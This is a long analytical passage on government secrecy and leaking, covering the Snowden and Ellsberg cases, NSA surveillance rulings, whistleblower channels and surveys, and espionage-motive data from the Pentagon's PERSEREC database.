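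The number he handed over is smaller, but nobody has published an official count. Sanchez wrote in a Guardian commentary that Greenwald, who had full access to the collection, described it as "tens of thousands" of documents. Intelligence agencies tried to reconstruct it by assuming that Snowden had collected certain other files along with those that appeared in the press, and they believed that journalists held those files too. Snowden said he destroyed his hard drives after giving the journalists their copies and brought nothing to Russia, where he flew that June.

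By August 2016, press outlets had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million documents, or fewer than about 1,500. Snowden had left journalists to choose what to print rather than posting the collection online himself. His lawyer Ben Wizner said they did this "responsibly and carefully", in a statement quoted in the International Business Times' *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. The small share they published is evidence that they showed restraint, but it doesn't show that they judged each document correctly. They also had to keep the unpublished files safe from foreign intelligence services, with far fewer resources than the NSA.

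### Later rulings on the telephone programme

In January 2014 the oversight board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. Treating the whole nation's records as "relevant" removed any limit on the word's meaning. The statute did not provide for orders making companies supply new records every day. It also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed that the programme was illegal, according to press coverage excerpted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*.

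The board, which had access to classified material, also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. But the board saw no evidence of bad faith by officials, and attributed the NSA's breaches of the court's rules mainly to the programme's size and technical complexity.

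Federal appeals courts later reached the same conclusion about the statute. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a unanimous three-judge panel of the Second Circuit held that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The judges called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order the NSA to stop it. The programme ended later that year, after Congress changed the law.

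In a second ruling, *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the collection of telephone records had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might have violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Four Somali immigrants had appealed their convictions for sending, or conspiring to send, $10,900 to a foreign terrorist organisation. The judges upheld the convictions because the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it.

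These rulings strongly support Snowden's objection to the telephone programme. They do not cover his other disclosures, many of which concerned surveillance of foreigners under different laws.

### Official claims of damage from the Snowden leak

The House committee said that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" to national security. It claimed that his disclosures had led the United States to lose intelligence sources that had saved American lives, and that repairing the damage would eventually cost billions of dollars. It also said that most of the 1.5 million documents concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with individual privacy. That could well be true of the files he accessed, but it is little evidence about the small fraction that journalists printed.

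The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies measured the damage differently. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million files as a precaution and had identified 13 high-risk issues by June 2016. Eight of them concerned military capabilities, and the committee said American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had obtained the information. The intelligence agencies assessed only the documents that had appeared in the press, and as of May 2016 they had no plans to assess the rest. According to emptywheel, this suggests they did not think adversaries had the other files. They may also have decided such a large review was not worth doing.

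It therefore matters whether Russia obtained anything from Snowden, but the public evidence is thin. The committee says he has had contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow, and cites a Russian legislator who said in 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence. Snowden denies sharing the full collection with anyone. The Century Foundation disputes the claim that he fled to Russia, saying he was trying to reach Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport and stranded him at a Moscow airport.

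Most of the evidence for the damage remains classified. The committee illustrated "massive damage" with a list of examples, but censors removed almost all of it before publication. In its first assessment, from December 2013, the Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering", but the version it released lacks specifics, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak ‘staggering’ but lacks specifics*. Sanchez adds that the government classifies documents as top secret when it expects their disclosure to cause exceptionally grave damage, so an assessment that relies on those labels will find grave damage almost automatically.

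Wizner said the committee could not point to any credible evidence of harm, but the lack of public evidence supports Snowden less than Wizner suggests, because a government that had lost an intelligence source would have good reasons not to describe the loss. Still, officials claimed in 1971 that the Pentagon Papers would cause serious harm, and Delmas found that no evidence of it emerged. An outsider can reasonably believe the Snowden leak did some damage without accepting the committee's account of how much.

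### How the two objections compare

Ellsberg objected both to the wrongdoing that secrecy hid and to keeping information from people entitled to it. He told a reporter in 1971 that he had wanted to raise the issue of "personal responsibility and accountability of officials", a remark he reproduces on his website. Misleading voters about a war is a serious wrong but not necessarily a crime, so an inspector looking for broken rules might have found nothing to report. Ellsberg thought that Congress and the public had to see the record to judge the officials responsible.

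Snowden's objection also combined the two. Appeals courts later agreed with him that the collection of telephone records was illegal, but when he leaked the documents, the only court that had ruled on the programme had repeatedly approved it. His complaint that the public had been denied a debate was stronger at the time, because the government kept even its interpretation of the law secret.

Ellsberg and Snowden wanted the public to know what the government was doing so that the public could make it stop. Neither shared Hall's objection to monopoly. Ellsberg did not want another country to have American war plans, and Snowden did not want more agencies to hold everyone's telephone records.

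The evidence that each man acted on his stated objection is stronger for Ellsberg than for Snowden. Ellsberg had read the study he released, most of it bore directly on his complaint, and he held back the part he considered most sensitive. Snowden later called the March 2013 testimony of James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, his "breaking point". But the House committee found that he began mass downloads eight months before that testimony, and two weeks after a reprimand over a workplace dispute. The committee also cites a co-worker who recalled Snowden having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission, though its staff heard this second-hand from an agency lawyer. A second colleague remembered him criticising bills he thought would harm online privacy, which fits his later explanation better.

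The timing weakens Snowden's account of when he decided to act, but it doesn't show that he acted mainly out of a grudge. He may have started collecting files before he knew what he would do with them. He chose to disclose the telephone programme early, which is good evidence that he cared about what the public knew. The size of the collection is harder to explain that way, because so much of it concerned other things.

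## Do principled leakers try internal channels first?

The cases give uneven support to the common defense that leakers go public only after official routes have failed. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to his superiors, to Congress and to an inspector general before he went to the press. Ellsberg spent more than a year trying to interest senators in the Pentagon Papers, but he was asking them to make the study public. Snowden says he reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but neither the NSA nor the House Intelligence Committee found evidence that he did. As far as anyone knows, Hall never raised his worry with anyone in authority.

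### Ellsberg and the senators

Ellsberg began copying the study in October 1969. In November he started passing it to William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to Ellsberg's website. He hoped Fulbright would hold public hearings on the war.

Ellsberg recounts in his memoir *Secrets* that by late December 1970, Fulbright had nearly all of the Pentagon Papers, but no hearings were in prospect. Fulbright had asked the defense secretary several times for an official copy, without success, and talked of issuing a subpoena. His aide Norvil Jones worried that if the committee published classified papers without the administration's approval, the executive branch might refuse to send such material to the Senate at all. Fulbright also doubted that the study mattered much, asking, "Isn't it after all only history?"

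Jones suggested that Ellsberg give the study to the New York Times. Ellsberg had already considered this but thought it legally riskier than going through Congress. In January 1971 he tried two more senators. He spent about an hour sounding out Gaylord Nelson, decided Nelson would not do anything daring, and left without offering him the papers. George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed enthusiastically to read from the study on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects senators from being questioned about what they say. A week later McGovern called to say he couldn't do it.

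These approaches only loosely count as using internal channels. A Senate committee can lawfully hold classified documents and call officials to account, but Ellsberg had no permission to supply the study, and he wanted the senators to make it public rather than settle his complaint in private. He also thought prosecutors might hesitate if a prominent senator took his side. He had been better placed to object from within years earlier, when he worked at the Pentagon. He told Nelson he was sorry he had not done things he could have done then to stop the war.

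Ellsberg's approach to Congress delayed the leak. He first delivered material to Fulbright about 16 months before Sheehan obtained the study in March 1971. If Fulbright had held the hearings, Ellsberg might never have gone to a newspaper, though the public would still have learned much of what the Pentagon wanted to keep secret.

### Snowden's claim that he complained

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported the surveillance programmes to "more than 10 distinct officials, none of whom took any action". NSA investigators reviewed his email and the interviews with his former colleagues. Some remembered discussing the Constitution and online privacy with him, but none recalled him mentioning a specific NSA programme.

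In May 2014 the government released the one email from Snowden that it considered relevant. On April 5, 2013, during a training course on privacy rules, he had written to the NSA's general counsel's office about a slide that seemed to rank executive orders equally with laws passed by Congress, which he thought was wrong. A lawyer replied that an order could not override a statute and invited him to call to discuss it further. She later did not remember him calling.

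The question touched on a real dispute. The NSA conducts much of its surveillance abroad under an executive order, and one of Snowden's later disclosures concerned the use of overseas collection to get around a statute. But Snowden had asked it as a query about course material. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, first advised that releasing the email would not "necessarily prove him a liar", but changed his mind within two hours.

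Snowden called the release incomplete, and a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more records in June 2016. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About Surveillance Concerns, Documents Reveal* drew on more than 800 pages of them. They show that, around the time he sent the email, Snowden also went to a compliance trainer's desk. She said he seemed upset and complained that trick questions had made him fail a test on the rules for one of the surveillance programmes. The NSA had left this encounter out of its public statements. A senior official apologised to the agency's director for not telling him about it, and staff admitted privately that they could not be certain they had found everything.

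Snowden wrote on Twitter that the records proved he had "raised Constitutional concerns", as VICE News reported. Two commentators on the national-security law site Lawfare disagreed. Cordero (2016), in *Vice. Snowden. Fantasy*, found no support for the VICE headline after three readings, and Hennessey (2016), in *VICE's Vice*, also denied that the records vindicated him. Their reading is stronger, because the records contain no complaint from Snowden about surveillance, although they do show that the NSA spoke with more confidence than its searches justified.

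The dates are also a problem for his account. An NSA special agent pointed out that Snowden sent the email in April 2013, four months after he first contacted Greenwald and three months after he contacted Poitras. Even a strongly worded complaint at that point would not have been an attempt to use official channels first.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reported "no evidence" that Edward Snowden had expressed concerns about intelligence activities to any oversight official. It noted that he knew how to reach one, since he had contacted the CIA's inspector general in 2006, less than three months after joining the agency, because he felt a supervisor was treating him unfairly. However, the committee interviewed neither Snowden nor his NSA colleagues, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. Its staff instead spoke to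 officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The finding therefore relies heavily on the government's own inquiries and does little to confirm them independently.

The two sides also disagree about whether Snowden could have complained safely. The committee said that existing laws and regulations protected him, and that contractors regularly brought it disclosures under a 1998 whistleblower law. Snowden had told the European Parliament in 2014 that the newer rules against retaliation did not cover intelligence contractors like him. In a rebuttal published by the Century Foundation, Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's files, wrote that the Washington Post had examined the committee's claim that he was protected and found it largely incorrect. In 2014 the NSA's director had to ask his deputy whether contractors had a whistleblower procedure.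 They did, but Litt told VICE News that the government could not change a contractor's relationship with his employer. Snowden could have taken a complaint to the committee, but he had little assurance of keeping his job if he did.

### Drake, Binney and the Pentagon's inspector general

Snowden also had the example of colleagues who had complained through official channels a decade earlier. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis of the NSA had favoured ThinThread, a prototype surveillance system. The agency's director chose a rival system, Trailblazer, under a multibillion-dollar contract, and the three men retired in October 2001. The next year they and Diane Roark, a Republican staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

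Drake still worked at the NSA. According to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016), he had already gone to senior officials there and then to members and staff of Congress, and he asked the inspector general's office to keep his part in the complaint anonymous. Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* says he did not formally sign the letter but gave information to the investigators.

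The inspector general's audit, finished in 2004, largely supported them. It concluded that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully do its job (quoted in emptywheel, 2011). But the inspector general did not release the report, and Washingtonian's sources said the group then realised that official channels would not give their concerns the attention they wanted. In Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*, a former adviser to a member of Congress writes that ThinThread's developers had also approached both congressional intelligence committees and the September 11 commission, and that none of them followed up.

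Wiebe recalled that the group discussed what he called "the nuclear option", contacting the press. Drake did so without telling the others, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). In 2007 FBI agents raided the homes of everyone who had complained. Democracy Now! reports that prosecutors charged Drake in 2010 and that he pleaded guilty the next year to unauthorised use of a government computer, a misdemeanour, and avoided jail. He had lost his job and security clearance, and could find work only in an Apple store.

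John Crane, who had handled whistleblower cases as an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, later alleged that his colleagues had helped the prosecution by revealing Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withholding and perhaps destroying evidence, and lying to a federal judge about it. In December 2010, Drake's lawyers had complained that the charges drew on what Drake had told the inspector general in confidence.

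In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane's charges were true, according to The Nation. Government Executive (2016) reported more cautiously that the office had so far referred one of his charges to the Justice Department for investigation. In both accounts, the charges still had to be investigated and had not been proven.

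The inspector general's office had already rejected Drake's own retaliation claim after reviewing only five months of the ten years it covered, according to a press release carried by Common Dreams, *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015).

### How their treatment could affect later insiders

Prosecutors charged Drake after he had gone to the press, which could discourage leaking. But agents also raided the homes of four people who, according to The Intercept, had only complained through official channels. An NSA employee who followed the story might have concluded that an official complaint was nearly as dangerous as a leak and much less likely to change anything.

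In remarks The Nation quotes, Snowden said that at the NSA "everybody knew" the official process was "a career-ender at best" for anything more serious than workplace harassment. He also said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden.

Drake's experience may have influenced how much Snowden took, as well as whether he leaked. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, told The Nation that earlier critics of NSA surveillance had failed because officials denied their claims and classified all the evidence. Snowden took the documents, so he could answer the denials. If other insiders reason the same way, punishing people who complain without documents could lead to larger leaks.

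Most of this testimony dates from 2016, three years after the leak, and comes from people with a stake in it. Devine's organisation had represented Snowden, Drake and Crane. Snowden's account of Drake's influence does not fit easily with his claim to have told more than ten officials. He said that an inspector general would "flush" a serious complaint "and you with it", and someone who believed that had little reason to make one. He might have spoken informally to colleagues and avoided the inspector general, but then he had not exhausted the official channels.

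### What surveys of employees show

Famous leakers are a small and unusual group, so surveys give a better idea of what employees in general do when they see something wrong. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) analyses a 2011 survey of US private-sector workers. In the previous 12 months, 45 percent had observed misconduct, and about two-thirds of those had reported it.

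Of the people who reported misconduct, 56 percent went first to their supervisor, 26 percent went first to higher management, and only 3 percent started outside the company. Eighteen percent eventually told someone outside, but 84 percent of that group, or about 15 percent of everyone who reported, had tried an internal report first. Two percent reported only to outsiders.

In the centre's 2005 survey, more of the employees who kept quiet thought that no corrective action would follow a report (59 percent) than feared retaliation (46 percent). Fear of retaliation also matters. In 2011, 74 percent of witnesses who felt they could question management without retaliation reported the misconduct they had seen, compared with 51 percent of those who feared it.

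Employees who report misconduct often say they suffer retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), from the same organisation under a new name, covered more than 5,000 US employees in December 2017. Of those who had reported misconduct, 44 percent said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22 percent in 2013. The 2020 figure was the highest the organisation had recorded in the United States, according to JD Supra's *ECI's Global Business Ethics Survey*. These figures reflect perceptions, and an employee may blame his report for a bad review he would have received anyway. But a colleague deciding whether to speak up hears the same accounts and has no better way to check them.

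The surveys are an imperfect guide to principled leaks. They cover many kinds of ordinary misconduct but not people who object to a secret that breaks no rule. The 18 percent figure is also not a rate of leaking, because someone who goes outside the company may be making a lawful report to a regulator.

### Does a failed complaint cause a leak?

Nearly everyone who reports misconduct complains internally first, including many people who never leak, so a leaker's earlier complaint is weak evidence of why he leaked. To show that rejection causes leaks, researchers would have to compare insiders whose complaints failed with similar insiders whose complaints succeeded. They can't make that comparison from histories of famous leaks, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to leak and seldom becomes known.

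Drake's group offers a small test of whether failed complaints lead to leaks. Five people made or supported the same complaint and were disappointed with the outcome, but only Drake is reported to have gone to the press. The failure may have pushed him to act, but it was not enough to make the others do the same. Drake also probably had more to disclose, because he still worked at the agency, while the three retired officials had left before they complained.

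Ellsberg's unsuccessful approaches seem to have determined when and how the study came out more than whether it did. He had copied it before offering it to Fulbright, and he told Jones he was prepared to go to the Times if he had to. The senators' refusals also did not persuade him that he was wrong. When his wife Patricia asked why he trusted his judgement over theirs, he said they might be right, but that he was the only one who had read the documents.

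Someone who has already decided to leak can also complain internally first, or exaggerate an old conversation afterwards, mainly to make the leak look like a last resort. There is no evidence that Snowden wrote his email for this purpose, and a question about a training slide would have served it poorly. He may, however, have exaggerated his efforts to raise concerns internally when he described them later.

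Employers have an incentive to deny that anyone complained. When the NSA searched Snowden's emails, it defined a concern as a "worried feeling or state of anxiety about NSA programs" and excluded emails that merely raised a matter for discussion. That definition could exclude an objection that a cautious employee phrased as a question.

### Objections that the channels cannot resolve

Inspectors general and compliance offices mostly check whether people followed the rules. Before Snowden's leak, the NSA inspector general's most regular notice to all staff was a request for reports of waste, fraud, mismanagement and abuse of authority. The inspector general did not send a notice explicitly telling staff to report possible violations of law until 2014. The complaint about Trailblazer suited this system well because it concerned wasted money, and the auditors could compare one project with another.

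Drake also objected to surveillance that he considered unconstitutional, but this wider objection is hard to find in the record of that investigation. emptywheel's *Did Thomas Drake Include Privacy Concerns in His Complaints* reviewed the filings in his criminal case and found that they described a dispute about which system worked better, apparently without mentioning privacy. He may have raised privacy elsewhere, as The Intercept's account of his earlier complaints suggests. People in his position may also limit their complaints to what an inspector can investigate. The inspector can then uphold the complaint without considering what troubled them most.

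The telephone programme would have been even harder to challenge through internal channels, because the surveillance court had approved it. An inspector general could have checked whether analysts were obeying the court's orders, but had no power to decide that the public should know about the programme. A complaint from Snowden would also have told the agencies and their overseers little new. A spokesman for Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told VICE News that agency leaders, inspectors general and the oversight committees had all known about mass surveillance, and that nobody fixed the problem until it became public.

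Oversight committees can do more than inspectors because their members can propose changes to a lawful policy. But they work largely in secret and may misjudge what the public would accept. After the leak, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the intelligence committees had failed to represent the full range of public concern about surveillance. If an insider thinks voters should decide, a closed hearing isn't enough, because it only informs more officials.

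Asking whether such an insider exhausted the internal channels therefore makes little sense unless one of them had the power to release the secret or change the policy. His failure to complain is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be for someone who had discovered a fraud. Someone who objects to a monopoly on a technology has even fewer options, since publicity alone would not give anyone else the technology. If Hall had gone to his superiors at Los Alamos, they could have reassured him or removed him from the project, but they had no authority to share the bomb with another country.

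## How well does a belief that a secret is illegitimate predict leaking?

Insiders who think a secret is illegitimate are probably more likely to leak it than colleagues who accept it, but most of them still keep it. Nobody has measured how large the difference is. The best public data on Americans who betrayed secrets come from a Defense Department database that does not record whether they held this belief and does not include people who kept secrets for comparison. Research on personality, workplace rules and whistleblowing provides some of the missing evidence.

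### Who is in the Pentagon's espionage database

The Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after Navy radioman John Walker was caught spying. Its researchers collect published information on Americans involved in espionage. Herbig and Wiskoff analysed 150 people in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002), and by Herbig's 2017 study the number had reached 209.

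Besides people convicted of espionage, the database includes people who only attempted it, defected or died before trial, or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence such as mishandling documents. But 186 of the 209 people in it committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled security information to a foreign government, and only seven were leakers.

The best-known principled leakers are missing from the database. Herbig and Wiskoff left out Hall and the other atomic spies to focus on the Cold War. Herbig excludes Snowden because no court has tried him, although the database includes some other people who fled before trial. Drake, whose only conviction was for a misdemeanour, is also absent. Herbig wrongly writes that the government did not prosecute Ellsberg after the Supreme Court ruling on the Pentagon Papers, when in fact his case went to trial.

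The contents of the database also depend on which cases the government chose to prosecute. A secret 1954 agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer an employee's suspected crime to the Justice Department. Officials often preferred to remove a spy quietly rather than discuss secrets in court. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and laws passed in 1978 and 1980 made espionage trials easier. Herbig and Wiskoff count 62 arrests in the 1980s, and they think spying seems to rise and fall over time mainly because prosecution policy changes.

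Few leaks led to prosecution. According to Herbig, agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but indicted none. The seven leakers in the database are therefore a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of a much larger group whose motives nobody has recorded.

### How the recorded motives changed

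PERSEREC's coders assign each person one or more of seven motives. If they assign several, they choose a primary one, a choice Herbig calls a subjective judgement.

The table gives the percentage of people for whom each motive was the only or primary one, grouped by when they began spying.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
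| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Coercion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but only barely in the last. Among people who began spying in 1990 or later, 25 acted mainly for money and 24 mainly from divided loyalties.

Herbig writes in the summary that money fell as a motive from 41 percent in the earliest period to 28 percent in the latest, but these are shares of all the motives recorded, so a person with three motives counts three times. Money was a main or secondary motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest period (55 percent), and divided loyalties were a motive for 30 (45 percent). The wish for recognition grew most, from 2 of the 68 people in the earliest period (3 percent) to 18 of the 67 in the latest (27 percent), though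 it was hardly ever the main motive.

Part of the change came from a wider definition of espionage. Classic espionage accounted for 95 percent of the people who began in the 1980s but only 78 percent of those who began later, because the authorities increasingly treated other offences as espionage. These included leaks, unregistered work for foreign governments, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to this wider definition, and also to easier travel and communication and the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

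Spying without pay does not show that a person acted on principle. In the latest period, 68 percent of spies were paid nothing. But of the 94 unpaid spies in all three periods, 46 went unpaid because investigators stopped them before they could deliver anything. Herbig identifies only 24 who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

### Why "divided loyalties" does not measure objection to secrecy

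The database has no separate category for ideology. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to "another country or cause" that a person puts before the United States. This covers communists, supporters of terrorist groups, and people attached to a second homeland. It could also cover someone who leaks a document because he thinks the public should see it, if the coder regards open government as a cause.

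An insider can sincerely appeal to conscience without objecting to secrecy. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, said at her sentencing in 2002 that she had "felt morally obligated" to help the island defend itself against American policy. She objected to how the United States treated Cuba, and could have passed on its military secrets while believing that governments are entitled to keep them.

Matthew Diaz, one of the seven leakers, did object to a secret. He was a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, the American base in Cuba that held terrorism suspects. In June 2004, a week before he arrived, the Supreme Court ruled that the detainees could challenge their detention in federal court. Lawyers who wanted to represent them asked for their names, and the government refused. Diaz thought the refusal was illegal and wrong because everyone had a right to a lawyer. In January 2005 he mailed a list of 551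 names to a civil rights lawyer in New York. He wanted to end the secret itself and had no foreign country or movement to serve.

Hall would also have been difficult to code. If the researchers had included him, they would probably have put him under divided loyalties because he trusted the Soviet Union, and they would not have recorded his objection to an American monopoly.

The rise in divided loyalties therefore does not show that more insiders came to reject secrecy. To find that out, researchers would have to record separately whether each offender thought the secret was wrongly kept, and ask employees who never disclosed anything the same question.

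### Personality and personal crises

Beliefs have a minor role in Wilder's CIA essay on the psychology of spying and leaking. She argues that personality weaknesses, a personal crisis and an opportunity together lead people to spy or leak. The weaknesses she stresses are psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. They can help cause a crisis, for example by getting someone dismissed, and the crisis then weakens the person's judgement further and makes disclosure look like a way out.

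On Wilder's account, a leaker's principle may be an excuse. A narcissistic employee can find admirers online who tell him he is leaking "for the greater good", or who encourage his wish for revenge on an employer that undervalued him. Wilder also warns that websites seeking leaks may manipulate someone in what he sees as a crisis of conscience.

Her theory is hard to test against the view that beliefs drive leaking. She says a crisis may be invisible to everyone else, as when a person silently carries a lasting rage, so the absence of an obvious crisis would not count against her theory. She also acknowledges that many people, perhaps most, have some of these personality traits and never do anything wrong. In her view, spies differ because they lack healthier traits, such as empathy or a habit of thinking about consequences, to balance the bad ones. She gives no figures comparing leakers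 with their colleagues, and she describes her conclusions about the digital age as provisional.

PERSEREC's figures give limited support to the idea that a personal crisis leads people to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of known spies had gone through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. In the larger group, Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 33 percent. The coders also looked for an event that seemed to push the person into acting, and identified an immediate financial crisis for 8 percent and a conflict at work or with another person for another 8 percent. Many records lacked this information, so the true shares could be higher.

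Without a comparison group, we cannot know whether any of these figures is unusual. Many employees who never spy also divorce, lose relatives or fall into debt. Some researchers Herbig cites also count marriages, births and promotions as sources of stress, and by that standard few employees would go several years without one.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of known spies had shown at least one of the warning signs in the government's guidelines for security clearances. They concluded that these signs still "cannot by themselves predict espionage", because they are common among people with clearances and espionage is rare. In 1985, the peak year, 35 Americans are known to have been spying or trying to, and about 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. The comparison suggests about one known spy for every 120,000 people cleared, although some spies had no clearance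 and others were never discovered.

A crisis and a belief can also both contribute to a leak. Someone may disapprove of a secret for years and leak it only when his marriage or career collapses. The crisis would then help explain when he leaked, and the belief would help explain what he chose to disclose.

### Legitimacy and rule-following at work

Research on ordinary rule-following gives better evidence that beliefs about legitimacy matter. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People who saw the legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought punishment was.

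In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tyler and Steven Blader also found that whether employees considered their company's rules legitimate and in line with their own values explained more of their rule-following than the rewards and punishments they expected. If the same is true of secrecy rules, an employer that relies only on threats neglects the stronger influence on most of its staff.

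Leaking differs from the conduct in these studies. Employees follow or break everyday rules constantly, usually with minor consequences, while a leak may happen once in a career and end in prison. An employee can also accept his employer's rules in general but reject one secret, which a question about company policy would not reveal. Diaz continued to work as a Navy lawyer while the authorities were investigating him.

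Whistleblowing is a closer comparison, because it also exposes the employee to retaliation. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) is a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. In it, characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with people's stated intention to report wrongdoing than with whether they actually reported it.

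People can easily tell a researcher that they would speak up when they have not yet had to think about their mortgage or their colleagues. So if a survey found that employees who reject secrecy are much more willing to leak, the belief would probably predict actual leaks less well than it predicts stated willingness. The gap between what people say they would do and what they do may be wider for leaking than for whistleblowing, since most whistleblowers break no law.

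### What studying only leakers leaves out

Histories of leaks start with people who leaked and identify what they had in common. They can show what share of leakers believed a secret was illegitimate, but an employer or a colleague wants to know what share of people with that belief will leak, which can be very different.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation has 10,000 insiders and 20 of them leak. Suppose also that 80 percent of the leakers and 10 percent of the other insiders think the secrecy is illegitimate. Then 1,014 insiders hold that belief, and 16 of them, or about 1.6 percent, leak.

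| | Leak | Keep the secret | Total | Share who leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the secrecy is illegitimate | 16 | 998 | 1,014 | 1.6% |
| Do not think so | 4 | 8,982 | 8,986 | 0.04% |
| All insiders | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Insiders who believe a secret is illegitimate are about 35 times as likely to leak it as those who do not. But 998 of the 1,014 who believe this, more than 98 percent, keep the secret, so a manager who treated them all as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

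The correlation between belief and leaking in this example is only about 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is low because leaking is so rare that even a strong influence leaves most people's behaviour unchanged. For rare acts, comparing the two rates is more useful than the correlation alone.

The result depends a lot on how common the belief is among people who do not leak. If 60 percent of non-leakers held it instead of 10 percent, believers would leak at a rate of about 0.27 percent and others at 0.10 percent, so believers would be less than three times as likely to leak. If 80 percent of non-leakers held it, the two rates would be the same, and knowing who held the belief would not help predict who leaks. In each case, a historian who interviewed only the 20 leakers would hear the same objection from 16 of them.

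No one knows what share of people who keep secrets believe the secrecy is illegitimate, partly because those who do have good reasons not to discuss it. There are a few examples from the Manhattan Project, where Bohr, Szilard and Rotblat shared Theodore Hall's worry about an American nuclear monopoly but did not spy.

Some of the 16 may also have come to see the secrecy as illegitimate only after leaking, which would make the belief look like a better predictor than it was. The fairest test would be to ask insiders for their views while they still have access and then follow them for years. However, employers are unlikely to publish such a study, and few employees would answer honestly.

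### What else has to be present

Herbig draws on a list of five elements she considers necessary for espionage: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of internal constraints, and external constraints that fail. A belief that secrecy is illegitimate can supply the motive and remove an internal constraint, because the insider no longer feels bound by his promise, but it does not supply the other three elements.

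Access to the secret is the most basic requirement for leaking, and it varies greatly among people with the same opinion. Diaz could print the detainees' names because he oversaw their potential contacts with lawyers. Many others at the base and many lawyers outside it may have agreed with him but could not have produced the list.

A trigger helps explain why a person acts on a particular day after long doubt. Herbig gives the example of someone going through a divorce who resists the idea of espionage until another lawyer's bill arrives. Diaz's trigger was the approaching end of his six-month posting, after which he would lose access to the names. He sent them on his last day. Departures are generally risky, according to research Herbig summarises, because people leaving an organisation often choose that moment to damage it or steal from it.

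The insider must also accept the personal consequences, or expect to avoid them. Public attention goes to leakers who seem ready to sacrifice themselves, but Diaz tried to stay anonymous. He cut the printout into 39 small pages, hid them inside a valentine and mailed them without his name. The lawyer who received them gave them to a federal court, and the FBI traced them to Diaz. A court-martial sentenced him to six months in prison and discharged him from the Navy. He later said he was ashamed that he had not shown the courage of his convictions. An employee with the same opinion but a stronger fear of being caught might not have leaked.

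Finally, the insider must see no better option. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can either leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more inclined to try voice first.

Resigning is enough for an employee who mainly wants a clear conscience. Rotblat, for example, could stop working on the bomb by resigning. But an employee who wants the secret to come out gains nothing by resigning, and he loses the access he would need if he later decided to leak. Objecting internally works only if someone with authority might listen. An insider is most likely to consider leaking when he has given up on objecting internally and resigning would solve nothing.

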